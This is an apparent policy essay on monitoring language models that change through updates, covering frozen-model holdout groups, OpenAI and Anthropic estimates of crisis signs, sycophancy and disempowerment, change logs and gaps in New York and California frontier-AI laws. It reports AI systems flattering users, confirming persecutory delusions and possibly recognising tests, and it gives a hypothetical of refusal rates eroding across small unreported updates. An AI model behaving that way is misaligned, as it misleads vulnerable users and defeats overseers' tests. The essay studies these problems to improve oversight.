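In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they call for early warning systems and stronger defences. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without being continuous with past technologies. The argument from precedent has the same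 weakness, because a model that recommends posts may be a poor guide to one that can attack a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media, and expect some uses of AI to resemble the first and others the second. When a vehicle fails, people can usually attribute the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. With a feed, the cause remains in dispute for years. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is like a faulty vehicle. The precedent of feeds applies to a chatbot that makes its user slightly more dependent each month, and it is discouraging for that kind of harm.

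### Whether small harms accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, usually attributed to an extremely capable AI. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She includes both recommender systems and language models among the sources of these disruptions.

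Her argument matters for monitoring because the harms interact. A company that monitors only its own product may find each harm tolerable, while nobody measures the combined effect of manipulation, misinformation and lost trust across many products.

The history of feeds supports part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, since small changes can add up and a company's experiments can miss some of the harm. But the experiments during the 2020 US election found no measurable change in political attitudes over three months. Kasirzadeh could answer that the treatment and control groups lived in the same society and that three months is too short. That is reasonable, but if such results never count against the hypothesis, its supporters need to say in advance what would.

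Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh more than the labels suggest. They expect slow, systemic harms such as eroded trust and a weakened press to matter more than a sudden catastrophe, but doubt these harms will threaten humanity's existence. They also think her account relies too much on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about companies pursuing their ordinary interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge not being clear enough that resilience, the capacity to absorb and adapt to harm, also matters for diffuse risks.

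Developers of both feeds and language models therefore need a way to notice slow change. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting critical thresholds for social risks would require historical evidence, expert judgement and regular updating, but she leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to others. Regular updating can hide the trend it is meant to track. For example, if a harmful tendency grows by 1% a month and a developer investigates only when it is 5% above the previous month's level, the developer will never investigate, although the tendency will be 27% stronger after two years (1.01²⁴ ≈ 1.27).

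The developer of a language model can avoid this by keeping a snapshot and asking it and the newer version the same questions two years later. That comparison could reveal the 27% rise, unless the newer version had also become better at recognising the questions as a test.

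## What would monitoring a changing language model require?

A developer with a snapshot can ask an old model and a new one the same questions, but that won't show whether people who have talked to the new model for a year depend on it more or hold more false beliefs. To measure effects like those, the developer would have to leave some people on the old model.

### Keeping some users on an old model

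*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposed that each year a platform with a recommender system freeze the experience of a random group of users for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. The platform would track how many people in each group still used it daily, what they reported in surveys, and measures of harm such as conflict or poor well-being. It would publish the results, and an independent auditor would check them every year. The platform could keep its individual changes secret, because the comparison gives only their combined effect.

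Language-model developers already run short comparisons between versions, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI's account of that update and Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults mention no group of users who stayed on an older version for months.

A large developer could do this with a tiny share of its users. If 0.07% of users show some sign of trouble in a given week, detecting a rise of one fifth would take about 570,000 people in each group, by the rule of thumb that platforms use to size their tests. Each group would be less than 0.1% of a service with 800 million weekly users, but more than 10% of one with five million.

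A frozen language model is also easier to maintain than a frozen feed. Moehring and colleagues warn that if engineers stop retraining the models behind a frozen feed, its users get artificially poor service, which makes the current feed look better than it is. But a language model that has missed a month of news still answers most questions as well as before.

The larger expense is keeping a frozen copy of the software around the model. Freezing only the weights would not have revealed any of the three Claude Code faults, because none of them was in the model. To catch such faults, a developer would have to freeze the whole product, and its engineers would have to run two copies for a year and make security repairs to both.

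#### Known faults

The main objection to keeping a group of users on an old model is that they remain exposed to its faults. If OpenAI had kept a random 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users on the sycophantic GPT-4o, 500,000 people would have continued using it for a year.

Moehring and colleagues allow an exception for changes that aim only to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue. Platforms could give those changes to both groups. On a feed this is fairly simple, because engineers can add the same demotion to the old ranking and the new one. A developer can likewise add an emergency instruction to an old chatbot's system prompt. But further training to reduce a harm also changes the rest of the model's behaviour, so the developer can't give it to the frozen group without ending the freeze.

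The developer would then have to end the comparison early. This is right when people are at risk, but the developer should publish the conditions for stopping beforehand. Otherwise, it could use a minor fault as an excuse to abandon an embarrassing experiment.

#### Consent

Most people in a platform's holdout never learn that they are in it, according to Moehring and colleagues. This secrecy is harder to defend when the product is a chatbot that people consult about an illness or a marriage. A developer could instead invite a random sample of users and randomise only those who accept, as the researchers did in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments. The two groups would still be comparable, although the results would describe only the kind of people who agree to take part.

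Developers can learn some of the same things without keeping anyone on an old model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test that uses conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Anthropic gave a newer model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as its own, and graded its next answer. In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

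This test exposes no users to a bad model, and a developer can repeat it at any time. However, it uses cases that older models handled badly, so it can show whether old faults have lessened but is poor at finding new ones. It also checks only a single answer, and measuring how a year of such answers affects people requires comparing groups of people.

### Estimating harm from real conversations

Developers can also look for signs of harm in users' messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also reported how often two versions of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult test conversations.

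| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | August GPT-5 met the standard | Updated GPT-5 met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning.

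These percentages describe the users' condition, which ChatGPT may have had no part in causing. Some people would be in crisis every week however well the chatbot answered them. The scores for the two versions of GPT-5 are more informative about the model, and they offer a likely explanation for the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found between August and October under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". OpenAI had retrained the model to respond better to distressed users and kept calling it GPT-5.

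OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% to 80%. But it used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a large improvement by that standard was likely. More than 170 clinicians also helped, and some of them compared answers without the automated graders. These clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

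#### Whether the figures can be repeated

OpenAI warned that its future estimates might not be comparable with these, because its methods would keep changing. Pinterest's prevalence estimates carry the same risk. If a new detector wrongly flagged 0.06% of healthy users instead of 0.03%, OpenAI's published estimate would rise from 0.07% to 0.10% even if no one's health had changed.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new estimates, but it reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations.

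Anthropic came closer to measuring a trend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

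Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Anthropic's summary puts the rate of severe cases at 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues found signs that some people had acted on what Claude told them, for example by ending relationships or sending messages they regretted.

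The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, always answering "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The first filter also lost about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which it keeps longer. They used more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They applied the same instructions to the whole period, so a change of detector can't explain the rise.

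A change in who gave feedback might explain the increase in cases. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may complain less about wrong answers, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. Cases also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. The increase began at roughly the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, whereas a fault in a new model should appear as soon as people start using it. Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

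Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. Both findings could be correct, because a less flattering model can still do more harm in total if more people bring it their private suspicions. That year, fixed tests alone would have shown an improvement, while rated conversations alone would have shown the problem getting worse.

User ratings were a poor guide to harm. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only when people seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, and people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

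Anthropic's later study of personal guidance examined a million conversations from March and April 2026. It measured sycophancy in requests for advice, which it found in 9% of them. Because it did not repeat the earlier measurement, its 9% can't be compared with the 0.076%.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% can't be compared because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. In OpenAI's data, the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania was seven times the share of messages that did.

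Developers could make these estimates comparable over time at modest cost by drawing a random sample on the same schedule, keeping the definitions fixed, and running the old and new detectors on the same month's conversations whenever they change detectors. Readers could then see how much of a jump came from the new detector. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so another company could apply them to its own conversations. Storing chats longer would let staff re-examine them with better tools, but it would also mean keeping people's most private conversations for years.

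### Logs and independent tests

A public change log would help outsiders interpret a shift in any of these figures. Companies already publish partial logs, such as Together AI's, which confirmed one of the changes Chauvin and colleagues had detected.

A useful log would cover everything that can change an answer: the weights, the system prompt, default settings, memory, tools and the rules that send some conversations to a different model. Software should write the log, because a copy that staff update by hand can miss a crucial line, as xAI's list of Grok's prompts did. Each entry should also give the share of users affected, because two people may have different versions on the same day.

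This would take little extra work, since a company already has to record such changes to be able to undo them. Developers may object that publishing a prompt helps people get around it or tells competitors what is coming. To address this, they could publish the date and kind of change at once and the full text some weeks later. Nobody could read every entry at Cursor's pace of up to four new models a day, but a researcher who had found something odd could still look up what changed that day.

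Outsiders can't take such a log on trust, but cheap checks of the model's log probabilities could reveal a change that the provider had left out. The checks couldn't show what caused a change, so outsiders would still need the log to learn, for example, whether the provider had replaced the model or only moved it to new hardware.

Tests of behaviour need more money and time. A monthly repeat of the 28 website conversations that Kirgis and colleagues graded would mean 336 conversations a year for each set of prompts, for one chatbot. Businesses that build on someone else's model have a reason to share that work. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend that organisations report how a system's behaviour shifts with updates and retest what they previously checked. A hospital's results would be more useful to other hospitals than a general benchmark, although the hospital may not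 want to publicise its assistant's mistakes.

#### Protecting researchers

Anyone who tests whether a chatbot will encourage a delusion or explain how to make a weapon has to behave like a user the company would want to ban. Social media platforms have banned researchers' accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

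A company will reasonably ask how it can tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. The proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, and would have researchers follow rules on reporting flaws. Banning a researcher's account is especially harmful to repeated tests, because it breaks the series and a new account may not get the same treatment as the old one.

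This kind of protection doesn't give researchers any conversations to study. The EU's Digital Services Act covers access to public posts, but most chats are private. Users could donate their chats, as some have done with their TikTok histories. Or researchers could write grading instructions for the company to run on its own data, and the company would return only percentages. Anthropic's staff did something similar, using software that summarised groups of conversations so that nobody had to read a particular person's chats. An auditor would still need to check that the company had drawn the sample fairly.

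### Updates and the law

Most of these practices are voluntary, but New York and California now require developers to publish a report on a frontier model. New York's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law uses the same threshold.

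California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before or when they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The National Law Review lists this duty among those already in force. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains the same phrase, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The original New York law had no such duty, and legislators added it to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

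Large developers mostly decide for themselves when a model counts as "substantially modified". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the safety framework they must publish has to address when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Cooley notes that New York copied its framework requirements from California.

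#### Two hundred small updates

Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests when its developer publishes the report, and the developer's framework treats a fall of five percentage points as substantial. The developer then makes 200 updates, each of which lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 points, so the rate falls to 78%. The updates would take 50 days at Cursor's fastest pace.

| Version used for comparison | Largest fall the developer would find | New reports |
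|---|---|---|
| The one before each update | 0.1 points | None |
| The one in the latest report | 5 points, after updates 50, 100, 150 and 200 | Four |

Both states use the phrase "an existing frontier model", which does not settle whether an updated model should be compared with the one in use the day before or the one described in the last published report. A developer that chose the first reading could go from 98% to 78% without ever publishing another report. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a report is no use once the model it describes has been replaced.

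Even a developer that adopted the second reading could miss the change. Kaplan's test with 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. With a test of that size, the developer probably wouldn't notice the change until after the 110th update, and might still not have noticed it by the 200th.

Some changes fall outside the wording. Anthropic made Claude Code worse by lowering its reasoning setting and adding a 25-word limit, but neither change altered a model, so it would be hard to call the result a modified version of one. New York's law also exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Cursor does more than that because it retrains all of Composer's weights, but the law would still apply only if Composer's training passed the computing threshold.

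Even a new report might not reveal the problem. Cooley lists the release date, supported languages and intended uses among the required contents. The frameworks concern catastrophic risk, so a model that became more flattering or more willing to confirm delusions would probably not count as substantially modified.

California is stricter about changes to the framework itself. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The section has no similar deadline for reviewing a model that the developer has changed gradually.

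#### Other triggers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, avoids part of this problem. Under the version published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models must update a model's report when they have reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, which could happen after further training or access to new tools. Small changes add up because the model is compared with the latest report. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. All 200 updates could still fall between two of those dates. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not see them.

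Requiring a report after every update would be excessive, since Cursor would have to write as many as 1,460 a year. Critics already call SB 53 unduly burdensome, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Reporting at a fixed interval takes less work and is harder to avoid, because nobody has to decide whether a change was substantial.

In a column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, a lawyer argues that tests before release and thresholds based on computing power will both fail once models keep learning in use. A small model might grow more capable than its size suggests, and a model that a law firm trained on its own work might become very good at finding loopholes for criminals. He would make whoever deploys such a model strictly liable for any harm it causes, while its maker would be responsible only for providing safeguards that survive further training. He compares this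 to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter.

That division suits a law firm that trains its own copy, but not Composer, because Cursor learns from all its users at once and sends the updated model back to them, so it is both the maker and the deployer. Liability also doesn't help much with gradual harm, because a user would have to prove what a model had told her months earlier and that an update was to blame. She could not do that without a log and a saved copy of the model.

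New York could close the gap more simply, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act can make rules. It could require developers to compare each update with the last model they reported on, and to publish a new report at least every six months while the model keeps changing. For the developer in the example, the first rule would mean four reports in 50 days, provided its tests could detect a five-point fall.
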